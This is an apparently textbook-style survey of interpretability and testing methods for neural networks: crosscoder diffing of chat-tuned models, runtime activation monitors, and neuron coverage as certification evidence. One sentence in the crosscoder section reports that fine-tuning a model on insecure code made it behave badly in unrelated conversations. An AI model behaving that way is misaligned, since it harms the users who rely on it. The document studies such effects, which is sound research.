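Many of these features turned out not to be new. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after it was fine-tuned into a chatbot. A standard crosscoder, trained on the middle layer of both versions, found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most of them were also in the original, but the crosscoder missed them there for two reasons, both due to its penalty for long directions.

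The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature is present with strength 1, and its true direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the original. If the crosscoder gives it length d in the original, that adds (0.1 − d)² to the squared error and λ·d to the penalty. The total is lowest at d = 0.1 − λ/2, so any λ of 0.2 or more reduces the length to zero. The feature then seems absent from the original model, although it is only weaker there.

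The second reason is that the crosscoder can split a shared feature in two. A shared feature with strength f and a length of 1 in each model adds λ × f × (1 + 1) to the penalty. Two separate features with the same strength and length, one for each model, add λ × (f + f), which is the same amount. Because the penalty does not favor the shared version, one feature may appear lost and another new when nothing has changed. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions in the two models.

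They developed a check called Latent Scaling to detect false features. It finds the multiple of the feature's chat-model direction that best fits the original model's activations, then the multiple that best fits the chat model's activations. The first multiple divided by the second is close to 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and close to 1 for one that both models have equally. Applying the check separately to what the crosscoder reconstructed and to what it missed shows whether splitting or shrinkage caused the false feature.

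They also trained the crosscoder with BatchTopK, their preferred version, which replaces the penalty on length with a fixed limit on how many features can be active in each batch of inputs. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes weak directions to zero. A shared feature counts twice toward the limit if it is split, so training now favours keeping it whole. With this version, most features that seemed new passed the check. They found similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models fine-tuned for reasoning and medicine.

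The new features were often easy to interpret. One responded to users who stated false information, and several others related to refusing requests. Another reached an activation of 57.1 when a user asked the model "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 for "When are people scared?" About 40% of the features were mainly active on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

An interpretable feature may still have no influence on behaviour, so Minder and colleagues tested this. They added the new features to the original model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the next-token predictions were from the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ into two halves by Δ. Over the first nine tokens they scored, the higher half closed 50% of the gap between the two models and the lower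 half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, a high Δ did not indicate which features affected the predictions most.

This is much stronger evidence than a difference in coverage or CKA, because it links a specific internal change to a change in behaviour. But it doesn't fully account for the fine-tuning. Using all the features closed 78% of the gap over those nine tokens and 59% over full responses, where the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the features did. The experiments covered one layer of a small model. The method also can't distinguish a concept that the model learned in fine-tuning from an old one that it now uses in different situations, so even a feature that passes every check may represent an old concept.

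Crosscoders can also miss real changes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that their training favours shared features, because one shared feature reduces the error for both models at once. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to find the subtle changes that fine-tuning on a narrow task produces, and proposes a version designed to find them. Such changes can matter a great deal. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. So if a crosscoder finds no new features, that is only weak evidence that retraining was harmless.

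### What practitioners do

There is little research on how people investigate unwanted behaviour in their own networks. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) reports early results from interviews with four academic researchers, one of whom had also worked in industry. Their accounts are specific, but four people are too few to represent the profession.

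They usually looked at the data first. One said that a network's poor results at the beginning usually come from its input, and several checked by hand that the data had the right shape at each stage. They also relied on print statements, small tests, and tools such as Weights & Biases and Comet ML, which record and plot measurements during training. One had written scripts that enter the details of every failure in a table to make patterns visible. Another preferred to ask ChatGPT for debugging code and refine it over several rounds.

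In Zohra and Johnson's interviews, internal state came up mainly in simple health checks. One participant looked at the minimum and maximum of each layer, noticed that the values in the network's middle layers were exploding, and fixed the problem with normalisation. Another argued against stopping training when the error levels off, because the network is still learning as long as its gradients are changing. None of the methods Zohra and Johnson describe from the interviews involved neuron coverage, CKA or crosscoders.

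The participants wanted tools that suggest remedies as well as report symptoms, but they doubted that one tool could do everything. One warned that the more an integrated tool does, the more assumptions it has to make, and the sooner one of them fails. The same researcher had once found that a model was much less accurate on names that sounded typical of a particular ethnic group. The remedy was to find datasets with many such names and retrain the model.

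## Comparing inputs at prediction time with the training data

The weights stay fixed after deployment, but a new input can still put the model into a state that didn't occur in training. A runtime monitor is a program that checks for this while the model runs. It scores each input's activation trace and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

### Setting up a monitor

Monitors differ mainly in how they calculate the score. The rest of the procedure is much the same:

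1. Run the training data through the deployed model and store the activation traces of one or more layers, or a summary of them.
2. Choose a score for how far a new trace lies from the stored ones.
3. Score held-out inputs, which come from the same source as the training data but played no part in training. Set the threshold so that only an acceptable share of them raises an alarm.
4. Measure false alarms and misses on further inputs with known answers, including unfamiliar ones like those the model may meet in use.
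5. Decide what an alarm should trigger.

Step 3 needs held-out inputs because the reference already contains the training inputs' traces. A training input's distance to the nearest stored trace is zero, so a threshold based on training inputs would be far too strict.

The engineer also has to decide whether a false alarm means an alarm on an input that resembles the training data or an alarm on an input that the model gets right. A monitor can do well by one definition and badly by the other, because models often get unfamiliar inputs right.

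When unfamiliar inputs are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 90% of these but also 1% of ordinary inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it raises 90 justified alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are justified. Stopping a machine for every alarm would be impractical at this rate. Saving the flagged inputs for someone to label later would take much less effort, and engineers could use them for retraining.

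A single alarm is weak evidence of distribution shift, but a rise in the alarm rate is much stronger evidence. If a monitor flags 1% of held-out inputs and later flags 3% of 10,000 inputs after deployment, it has raised 300 alarms instead of the expected 100 or so. If the inputs are independent, chance would rarely move the count more than 30 away from the expected 100.

### Activations outside the training range

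The simplest reference is the range between each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) calls a monitor that uses this range a min-max monitor. In the example network, such a monitor would flag input E = (3, 1) because three of the four hidden neurons exceed their training maximums.

Ordinary inputs also cross these boundaries, though, as they do with strong activation coverage. With 5,000 reference texts, a new text from the same source has a 1 in 5,001 chance of giving any particular neuron its highest activation so far. Ren and colleagues count 745,472 neurons in Llama-2 7B, so a new text would produce an average of 149 new maximums and about as many new minimums. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever any neuron left its range would probably flag most texts. The engineer could instead count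 the neurons outside their ranges and use held-out texts to set the alarm threshold.

Checking each neuron's range separately also misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. The example network gets the earlier input (−1, −2) wrong, even though every hidden neuron stays within its training range. But this input activates h3 without h1, which no training input did.

### Stored on-off patterns

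*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) proposed a monitor that detects such combinations. It records which neurons in a ReLU layer near the output are on, and stores the patterns of all correctly classified training inputs separately for each class. At prediction time, it compares each new input's pattern with those stored for the predicted class, and raises an alarm if the pattern differs from every one of them in more than γ neurons. The number of differing neurons is called the Hamming distance.

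If 1 means on and 0 means off, the example network's class 1 patterns are 1010 for A and 1110 for D. E has the pattern 1111, which differs from D's in one place, so the monitor raises an alarm if γ is 0 but not if γ is 1. The input (−1, −2) has the pattern 0010, and the network predicts class 0 for it. The stored patterns for class 0 are 0100 and 1100, which differ from 0010 in two and three places, so the monitor raises an alarm for this error with either setting.

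Increasing γ quickly makes the monitor less selective. With γ = 1, it accepts 8 of the 16 possible patterns as class 1, including 1100, which only C, a class 0 input, produced in training.

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on one 40-neuron layer of a digit classifier with an error rate of 1.19%. Their reported percentages correspond to the following counts for 10,000 images.

| Differences allowed (γ) | Alarms | Alarms on wrong answers | Wrong answers without an alarm |
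|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 |

Raising γ from 0 to 2 makes an alarm about three times as likely to indicate a wrong answer, but the monitor then misses 100 of the 119 errors. Cheng and colleagues emphasize the share of alarms that are justified, but an engineer who needs to catch errors would care more about the last column.

A second test, on stop signs, gave better results. As γ rose from 0 to 3, the share of images that raised an alarm fell from 32.92% to 4.58%, and the share of those alarms where the network's answer was wrong rose from 10.13% to 54.54%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images, in which the alarms fell from 79 to 11 and the errors among them from 8 to 6. With only 11 alarms, the 54.54% is a rough estimate. Cheng and colleagues propose choosing γ on validation images and also report their results on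 validation images, so an engineer would need a further set to confirm the rates.

They argue that this method is easier to certify than a statistical one because it raises an alarm only when no correctly classified training input of the predicted class had a pattern within the allowed distance. A flagged prediction can still be correct, as it was for 41 of the 60 images flagged at γ = 2.

Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact structure in which each lookup takes at most one step per neuron. In practice, the diagram can handle only about 200 neurons. For wider layers, they keep only the neurons that most influence the predicted class, measured by how much the output changes when the neuron's value changes slightly. In the example network, this rule would drop h3 and h4, because their outgoing weights are zero. E would then have the same pattern as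 D and raise no alarm. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview, describes later versions that count the differing bits instead of using a diagram.

On-off patterns discard the size of each activation. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring* therefore also uses two bits per neuron, which can represent four intervals of its value. According to the overview, the Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. For example, if the four intervals are coded in order as 00, 01, 10 and 11, moving from the second to the third changes two bits, while moving from the first to the third changes only one.

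*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring* also addresses false alarms caused by tiny changes in the input. Its monitor calculates and stores every pattern that a bounded change to a training input could produce. If each value of D can change by 0.1, the sum in h4 can lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2, so the monitor stores both 1110 and 1111 for D. E has the pattern 1111, so it no longer raises an alarm, although it lies far outside that bound. Storing more patterns prevents some false alarms but also makes the monitor accept inputs that only happen to share a stored pattern.

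### Surprise adequacy

Surprise adequacy replaces the yes-or-no lookup with a continuous score. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) introduced two versions, one based on likelihood and one on distance. They designed both for choosing test inputs, but a monitor can also use the scores.

**Likelihood-based surprise** estimates how densely the training traces fill the region around a new trace:

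density(x) = average over training inputs xi of K(trace of x − trace of xi)

LSA(x) = −log density(x)

K is a bell-shaped function that is highest when the two traces are equal. A setting called the bandwidth determines its width. For a classifier, Kim and colleagues use only training inputs with the same predicted class as x.

This example uses only h1 and a bandwidth of 1. The class 1 training inputs A and D have activations of 1 and 2, and E has 3. The bell curve has a height of 0.054 at a distance of 2 and 0.242 at a distance of 1. The density at E is the average of these heights, 0.148, which gives E a surprise of 1.91, compared with 1.14 for D.

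To save computation, the method uses one layer at a time and drops neurons whose activations hardly vary across the training inputs. In the example network, it would drop h4, which is zero for every training input. It would therefore ignore the only neuron that E newly activates.

**Distance-based surprise** needs no density estimate, but it works only for classifiers:

DSA(x) = a ÷ b

Here a is the distance from the trace of x to the nearest training trace with the same predicted class, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest training trace of any other class.

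E has the hidden activations (3, 1, 2, 1), and the network predicts class 1 for it. The nearest class 1 trace is D's, (2, 1, 1, 0), at a distance of √(1² + 0² + 1² + 1²) = √3. The trace nearest to D's in the other class is C's, (1, 1, 0, 0), at a distance of √2. The score is √3 ÷ √2, or about 1.22, so E is farther from the nearest example of its own class than that example is from the other class.

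Yet the network classifies E with an output of y = 2, twice the highest output in training. Kim and colleagues reason that inputs closer to a class boundary are more surprising, but E lies beyond its class on the side away from the boundary. It still gets a high score because the score measures distance from the training examples in any direction. The input (10, 1) is a more extreme case, with a score of 9.8 and an output of 9.

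It also depends on scale, as several coverage criteria do. Rescaling h1 by 10, as before, lowers E's score from 1.22 to about 1.00 without changing any predictions. A threshold of 1.1 would therefore flag E in only one of the two versions of the network.

A later variant uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes each neuron's spread into account:

distance² = (trace − mean)ᵀ × (covariance matrix)⁻¹ × (trace − mean)

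For h1 and h2 on inputs A to D, the means are 1 and 0.75, the variances are 0.5 and 0.1875, and the covariance is zero. E's squared distance is 2² ÷ 0.5 + 0.25² ÷ 0.1875 = 8.33, so its distance is 2.89, compared with 1.53 for D. Rescaling h1 doesn't change these distances, and the monitor needs to store only the means and the covariance matrix. The formula fails if a neuron has zero variance, as h4 does, so the engineer has to drop such neurons or adjust the matrix. *MetaSel* (2025), a method for choosing tests for fine-tuned models, includes all three surprise scores in its experiments.

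### How well surprise detects altered inputs

Kim and colleagues tested whether surprise distinguishes adversarial examples from ordinary test images. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Random guessing would give 50%. Distance-based surprise, computed from all neurons, had an AUC of 97.0% to 99.4% on handwritten digits and 71.7% to 92.8% on the small photos of CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. The network was also less accurate on ordinary test images with higher surprise.

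How well surprise detects an attack can depend heavily on the layer where it is measured. On the digits, likelihood-based surprise detected the Carlini–Wagner attack with an AUC of 99.6% in a pooling layer but only 38.0% in the last hidden layer, where the altered images often had lower surprise scores than the ordinary ones. No single layer was best for every attack. On CIFAR-10, the last pooling layer gave an AUC of 99.8% for one attack and 63.5% for another, while the first pooling layer gave 78.9% and 93.3% for the same two attacks. Choosing a layer by its AUC therefore requires knowing which attack to expect.

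These figures are also optimistic because Kim and colleagues trained each detector on 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 adversarial examples from the same attack they used to evaluate it. In practice, an engineer rarely has examples of unfamiliar inputs in advance. An AUC also summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate at the threshold the engineer chooses.

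Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, examined the method's practical problems. Distance-based surprise compares every new trace with the stored ones, so comparing 10,000 inputs with 60,000 training traces takes hundreds of millions of distance calculations. Their faster implementation cut evaluation time by up to 97% without changing the method. Using a sample of the training traces saved more time and gave comparable results on handwritten digits.

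They also found that surprise can be highly sensitive to the randomness of training. Two networks with the same design and training data may be about equally accurate but differ in how well surprise detects unfamiliar inputs. After each retraining, an engineer therefore has to rebuild the reference, reset the threshold and measure the error rates again.

### Bayesian-network abstraction

Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, summarize several layers at once in a Bayesian network. This is a set of linked probability tables, and the engineer builds it in four steps:

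1. Record each chosen layer's values on the training data, before the activation function.
2. Reduce each layer to a few hidden features, which are weighted sums of neuron values, with a standard method such as principal component analysis.
3. Divide the range of each feature into intervals.
4. Count how often each interval occurs. For features after the first layer, count this separately for each combination of intervals in the layer before.

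The probability of a new input's state is the product of the matching entries, one from each table. Berthier and colleagues propose two monitors based on the tables. The first flags an input as an outlier if its state has zero probability. The second builds new tables from inputs collected in use and compares them with the training tables. A large difference indicates distribution shift.

A small version for the example network can use h1 and h2 as features, counting h1 as high above 1.5 and h2 as high above 0.5. Among inputs A to D, h1 is high for one and h2 for three. The one input with both high has class 1, and the two with only h2 high have class 0. E has high values of both and predicted class 1, so its probability is 1/4 × 3/4 × 1 = 3/16, and it raises no alarm. The input (1.2, 1) has low h1, high h2 and predicted class 1, so its probability is 3/4 × 3/4 × 0 = 0. It raises an alarm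 even though x1 is larger than x2 and the prediction is correct.

Adding an interval for values of h1 above 2, the training maximum, would change this outcome by giving E a probability of zero. Berthier and colleagues use such open-ended intervals for corner cases. They also prove that every training input has a probability above zero, but this doesn't limit the number of false alarms on new inputs. Their experiments tested how well the tables guide the generation of new test images, so they don't provide error rates for either monitor.

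*A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction* (Alshareef, 2023) tested whether the probabilities reveal a shift. Alshareef fitted Bayesian networks with 20,000 training images, using three layers and three features per layer. She then compared the probabilities of 10,000 ordinary test images with those of 10,000 adversarial ones, for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10. The probabilities differed noticeably for every attack except, in some cases, Carlini–Wagner. The result depended on how she divided the features into intervals, but very little on how she extracted them.

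This is evidence that the method can detect a shift when every image in a large set has changed. It is weaker evidence that the method would work in practice, where a few unfamiliar inputs may be mixed with many ordinary ones. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate for single inputs. With ten intervals per feature, each table after the first layer has 10 × 10³ = 10,000 entries, so 20,000 training images are likely to leave many entries empty. The rule that flags any input with zero probability could then flag many ordinary inputs.

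### The Dependability Kit in two projects

The Munich research institute fortiss developed the Neural Network Dependability Kit, which combined on-off monitoring with tools for checking training data, measuring coverage and testing resistance to noise. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes its use in two projects from 2019 and 2020.

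The first was a prototype by Ubotica that looked for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photos of the retina. The monitor stored the on-off patterns of a 512-neuron layer and accepted only exact matches. The table gives the results for 3,483 images, including the range of average confidence across the groups that Sahu and colleagues report.

| Where the monitor found the pattern | Images | Wrong answers | Average confidence |
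|---|---|---|---|
| In one class only | 3,334 | 720 (22%) | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| In both classes | 122 | 55 (45%) | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| In neither class | 27 | 9 (33%) | 0.92 to 0.98 |

If the monitor raises an alarm only when a pattern is missing, it flags 9 of the 784 wrong answers. It also flags 18 images that the network classified correctly. The error rate among these 27 flagged images is 33%, compared with 23% overall, but 27 images are too few to be sure of a difference.

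Whenever the pattern occurred in only one class, the network predicted that class. Sahu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network assigned classes according to the patterns it had learned. But the network calculates its answer from this layer, so the agreement isn't an independent check. The agreement also held for all 720 wrong answers in the first row.

Ubotica also used the stored patterns to find training images similar to the patient's and show them to doctors, which gives doctors more to examine than an alarm alone.

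Because coverage of the layer fell during training, the developers concluded that they could remove part of the network. Removing 74% of it more than halved the prediction time and lowered overall accuracy only from 77.0% to 76.9%, but accuracy on images with the disease fell from 63.0% to 59.1%.

The second project, by the company ISSD, detected pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels. It didn't use the runtime monitor, because human operators already checked the system's output. It therefore provides no evidence about how well runtime alarms work. The developers used the kit's other tools, for example to measure what share of the possible on-off combinations occurred in pairs of neurons in one layer. Coverage was 25.4% with 40 images and 25.6% with 509, and the small number of active neurons suggested that this network could be made smaller too.

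### Comparison with scores from the output

A simpler monitor uses only the model's output, for example raising an alarm when the model's confidence is low. It needs no recorded activations, so to justify recording them, an activation monitor should catch something that the simpler one misses.

In the retinopathy project, the 122 images with patterns from both classes had the highest error rate. Their average confidence was close to 0.5, where a two-class model gives both classes equal probability, so a confidence threshold would probably have caught most of them. It would have missed most of the 27 images without a stored pattern, since their average confidence was at least 0.92. These results suggest that activations can reveal unfamiliar inputs that a confidence threshold would miss, but few of the project's errors were on such inputs.

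Weiss and colleagues found that surprise did worse than the new methods in studies that used it as a baseline. One of these methods was DeepGini, which selects test inputs using only the predicted class probabilities:

DeepGini score = 1 − (sum of the squared class probabilities)

For two classes, the score is 0.5 if both have a probability of 0.5, and 0.095 if the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. The comparison favours outputs over activations, but researchers often set up their own method more carefully than the baseline, and choosing useful tests is a different task from detecting a shift in the inputs at prediction time.

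Distance-based surprise requires a predicted class, so it suits a language model that classifies texts but not one that generates them. Likelihood-based surprise and the Mahalanobis distance can work without classes, but they still need reference traces, and people outside the company that developed a model often can't access its training texts. An engineer without that access takes the reference traces from texts they consider normal, so an alarm means only that an input differs from those texts.

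The error rates above come from image classifiers, most of them small, and may not hold for a language model. An engineer can compare an activation monitor with an output score, such as the average probability of the generated tokens, on their own system by setting both to the same false-alarm rate on held-out texts. The monitor is worth the extra recording only if it then catches unfamiliar or wrongly answered texts that the output score misses.

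### Right answers in unfamiliar states, wrong answers in familiar ones

An activation monitor can raise an alarm on a correct answer because the network's internal state is unfamiliar, as with input E. Raising the threshold prevents such alarms, but the monitor then also misses unfamiliar inputs that the network gets wrong.

The opposite error occurs when the network gives a wrong answer in a familiar state. Inputs A to D fit the rule that class 1 means x1 is larger than x2, but they fit equally well the rule that x1 must be larger by at least 1. If the second rule is correct, the input (1.5, 1) belongs to class 0, but the network outputs 0.5 and so predicts class 1.

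All the hidden activations for this input lie within their training ranges, and the on-off pattern is the same as D's. Its distance-based surprise is 0.5, well below E's 1.22, so any threshold low enough to flag this wrong answer would also flag E's correct one. A monitor that compares new inputs with the training data can't determine which rule is correct, because those data don't contain enough information to decide. To find the error, the engineer needs the correct class for inputs like (1.5, 1).

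## Using coverage as assurance evidence

Neuron coverage is comparable to only a small part of what structural coverage does in software certification. Teams often appeal to structural coverage when they offer neuron coverage as assurance evidence, meaning recorded results that support a stated claim that a system is fit for its use. In certification, engineers take the correct answer for every test from a written requirement, and structural coverage then shows which parts of the code those tests did not exercise.

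### Structural coverage in aviation software

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C, a document from the standards body RTCA, as a way to show that airborne software meets its requirements. The coverage it requires depends on how much harm a failure could cause. If a failure could be catastrophic, the tests must achieve MC/DC, the strict criterion that inspired sign-sign coverage. One level down, they must exercise both outcomes of every decision, and at the level below that they must run every statement.

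Engineers write the tests from the requirements and look at coverage afterwards. Suppose a requirement calls for a warning when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up, and a programmer has added a branch that silences the warning when the flaps are retracted. No test based on the requirement enters that branch, so it shows up as a gap in the coverage report. The gap has four possible explanations, each with its own remedy:

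- The tests missed part of a requirement, so the engineers add tests.
- Nobody wrote down a requirement that the code fulfils, so they write it and derive tests from it.
- The code has no purpose, so they remove it.
- The code serves another version of the aircraft, so they show that it can't run in this one.

Writing a test just to enter the branch would raise the coverage figure without showing which explanation is right. Structural coverage is useful because it reveals gaps that people can then investigate.

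### Where the analogy breaks down

*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization, defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that specified requirements have been met. An engineer can verify a whole model in this sense, because someone can specify what the model should do, but not an individual neuron, which has no written requirement. Nobody specified that h4 in the example network should respond when x1 and x2 add up to more than 3, and in a real network training would produce such a rule.

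Without a requirement, the usual remedies for a gap mostly fail. An engineer who finds an inactive neuron has nothing from which to derive the missing test. Removing the neuron is a form of pruning, which may change the model's answers on inputs that nobody has tried. Showing that the neuron can never be active is sometimes possible, with this calculation:

highest possible sum = (positive weights × highest inputs) + (negative weights × lowest inputs) + bias

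For h4 with pixel values between 0 and 1, the formula gives 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, which confirms that h4 can't be active. Deeper in a network, the limit it gives is often too loose to show whether a neuron can be active. For example, a neuron might add ReLU(x1 − x2) to ReLU(x2 − x1) and subtract 1.5. Each term can reach 1, so the formula gives a limit of 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the neuron seems able to be active. But the two terms can't both be positive, so the true maximum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

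Covering a neuron is also weaker evidence of testing than covering a line of code. When a certification test runs a line of code, engineers compare the program's output with the expected result. A neuron counts as covered once its activation crosses the threshold, even if nobody knows the right answer for that input. ISO (2020), in its guidelines on testing AI-based systems, describes the difficulty of determining expected results as the main challenge in testing them. Neuron coverage is easy to measure because it does not require expected results, but for the same reason it cannot show that the network's answers are correct.

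Coverage records also go out of date sooner for neural networks than for ordinary software. If programmers change one module of ordinary software, they can often keep the test records for modules the change doesn't affect. After retraining a network, the team has to measure coverage again for the whole network, because any neuron may have changed.

The analogy holds in one respect. An engineer can treat a neuron that no test activates as a reason to look for missing tests, much as certification engineers use a coverage report. To do this, the engineer finds the training images that activate the neuron most. If these mostly show tunnels at night and the test suite has no such images, the engineer has found a gap that can be described in ordinary language and checked against the system's written requirements. This doesn't always work, because a neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

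### What standards and guidelines say

The 2020 guidelines, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, include a clause on white-box testing of neural networks, which uses the network's internals. The clause lists six coverage measures: neuron, threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer coverage. The document is a technical report, which ISO uses to publish information such as the state of the art. A supplier can cite it to show that neuron coverage is a recognized measure, but not that a particular percentage is enough.

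Johner Institute, a consultancy that works with medical device manufacturers, is scathing about the document. It objects that each measure gets only a couple of sentences, with no explanation of how valid the measure is for different inputs or network designs. It also says that counting a neuron as activated when its output is above zero fails for the sigmoid function. A sigmoid's output is always positive, and even a sum of −5 gives 0.007, so a single input would bring a sigmoid network to 100% coverage. Threshold coverage, which ISO lists separately, could avoid this with a threshold above zero, though someone would still have to choose it. Johner Institute concludes that auditors shouldn't request the report. It publishes its own guidelines, so it isn't a neutral critic, but its objection about the sigmoid function is correct.

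The November 2025 specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, covers many of the same topics as the 2020 report but doesn't formally replace it. The specification's catalogue entry links the two without describing either as a replacement, and ISO still lists the 2020 report as published. ISO closed a review of the 2020 report on 5 March 2026, so an assessor should check the report's status before relying on it.

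ISO shifts the emphasis in the newer document, asking testers to start from a system's risks and choose tests that address them. It discusses structure-based techniques, such as statement and branch coverage, under unit testing, where they address pieces of code "rather than the model as a whole". Model testing is a separate level that checks whether the model performs acceptably in its intended context. After deployment, ISO calls for periodically repeating the initial model tests, which check the model's behaviour and need no access to its neurons. The specification also has a subclause on specialist coverage measures (7.4.4). A supplier who relies on this subclause should name the measure and the risk it is meant to address.

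Japan's main guideline on the subject comes from AIST, the research institute that used neuron coverage to look for faulty training programs and data. The fourth edition, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン 第4版* (*Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*), came out in 2023. It was still the most recent edition named in a May course notice, AIST's *AI品質マネジメント講座 第7期のご案内* (2026). English readers may have an older text, because AIST's web page for the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* lists the third edition in English and the English version of the fourth as still to be published.

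The guideline's requirements bind only those who choose to adopt it. AIST divides quality into three levels and illustrates them with a camera module in a self-driving car. The car should not hit obstacles (quality in use), so the module should recognize objects in all the expected weather and at all times of day (external quality). That depends on properties that developers can check or build in, such as how comprehensive the training is (internal quality). A coverage figure could at best support a claim about internal quality, and the supplier would still need an argument linking internal quality to the safety of the car.

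One of AIST's 14 internal qualities, B-1 "coverage of datasets", concerns the data, so a supplier can't satisfy it just by reporting the share of neurons that were active. Evidence from model testing fits better under two others, the correctness and stability of the trained model. AIST discusses software testing for these two in a chapter it labels informational, which gives examples of techniques developers can use. In the technical report accompanying the guideline, AIST acknowledges that techniques for evaluating the internal qualities "have not been sufficiently established yet". A supplier who cites the guideline to support neuron coverage should therefore expect to justify the measure separately.

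QA4AI, a Japanese consortium for the quality assurance of AI products, has its own guideline, and AIST's guideline includes a section on how the two relate. They are separate documents, so a supplier's claim to follow one doesn't show that it follows the other.

The University of York's guidance gives an assessor more detail. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson include test completeness among the things to verify, meaning whether the tests exercised the model and covered its input domain sufficiently. Neuron coverage could help show whether the tests exercised the model. To check coverage of the input domain, someone must list the conditions in which the system will operate and compare the tests against that list.

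Ashmore and colleagues also want verification evidence to have three properties. It should be comprehensive, covering all the requirements and operating conditions. It should be relevant to the context; in their example, robustness to changes in weather matters more for a self-driving car than robustness to changes in image contrast. It should also be understandable to the people who use it, including its assumptions and limitations. A bare statement of "92% neuron coverage" has none of these properties, but a fuller record can be understandable and partly relevant to the context.

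Suppliers sometimes refer to a requirement that internal state be observable from training to prediction. Two items in Japanese guidance are close to this. Japan AISI asks that verification be possible from the training phase through to use, but it suggests documents and logs for this. The title of AIST's internal quality E-0, continuous monitoring and recording during operations, doesn't mention activations or training. An assessor who is told of a stronger requirement should ask for the document, edition and clause number.

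### A record for a vision model

Suppose a warehouse robot uses a camera model to label the aisle ahead as clear or blocked. The team wants to show that its test suite isn't unusually narrow. The details and figures in this record are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The test suite activates the model's neurons about as widely as a random set of held-out photos of the same size |
| Model | `aisle-v7.onnx`, SHA-256 hash `3f9a…c21e` (all 64 characters in the real record), run in prediction mode |
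| Layers | Three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters, and one fully connected layer with 256 neurons. Output layer left out |
| Neuron | One filter, averaged over all positions, or one unit of the fully connected layer. Recorded after ReLU |
| Threshold | For each neuron, the value it exceeded on 60 of the 60,000 training photos. Fixed on 3 March, before the first test run |
| Data | 2,400 labelled photos from the site, none of them generated or used in training |
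| Tolerance | At least 88%, the lowest coverage among 100 random sets of 2,400 held-out photos. Fixed on 3 March |
| Result | 432 of 480 neurons (90.0%). By layer: 32 of 32, 62 of 64, 120 of 128, and 218 of 256 |
| Follow-up | 29 of the 48 uncovered neurons respond most to training photos of wet floors, and the test suite has only 6 such photos. The team will add 200 |
| Limits | Doesn't show that the answers are right or that the model is robust. Applies only to the file with this hash |

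Setting a separate threshold for each neuron avoids the problem of scale, because when a neuron is rescaled, the team can recalculate its threshold to match its new activations.

The threshold also gives the result something to be compared with. Each neuron exceeds its threshold on one training photo in 1,000. If the test photos come from the same source and are independent of one another, the expected coverage is:

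1 − 0.999²⁴⁰⁰ = 90.9%

The result of 90.0% is therefore ordinary. If the suite instead consisted of 12 nearly identical video frames from each of 200 scenes, it would behave more like a set of 200 photos, with an expected coverage of 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18.1%. Counting photos would not reveal the difference, because both suites contain 2,400. The formula gives only an average, and coverage varies more between sets when neurons tend to fire together, so the tolerance in the record comes from real samples.

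The follow-up is probably the most useful entry for an assessor, because it connects the coverage figure to a condition the robot will encounter. It also means that passing the tolerance isn't enough, since the suite met its 88% target with almost no photos of wet floors.

### Which claims the record supports

The table lists several other claims the team might make from the same record, sorted by how well the record supports them.

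| Claim | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The suite took 432 of the 480 chosen neurons above their thresholds | Supported | Anyone with the file, the photos and the code can repeat the count |
| The suite activates neurons about as widely as a random set of the same size | Supported | The record makes this comparison directly |
| The test photos are varied | Partly supported | A suite of near copies usually scores lower, but adding noise to the copies can raise the score |
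| The suite covers the site's lighting and floor conditions | Partly supported | The follow-up found one gap. To rule out others, the team has to count the photos for each condition |
| Engineers can observe the model's internal state from training to prediction | Partly supported | The record covers four layers of one file. The claim also needs traces from checkpoints and from live inputs |
| The tests have found most of the model's faults | Unsupported | In experiments on language models, harmless changes raised coverage almost as much as errors did |
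| The model is robust | Unsupported | Coverage and robustness were hardly correlated in image classifiers, so the team has to test robustness directly |
| The deployed model behaves like the trained model | Unsupported | The hash identifies the file, but the team has to compare the outputs of the two versions |
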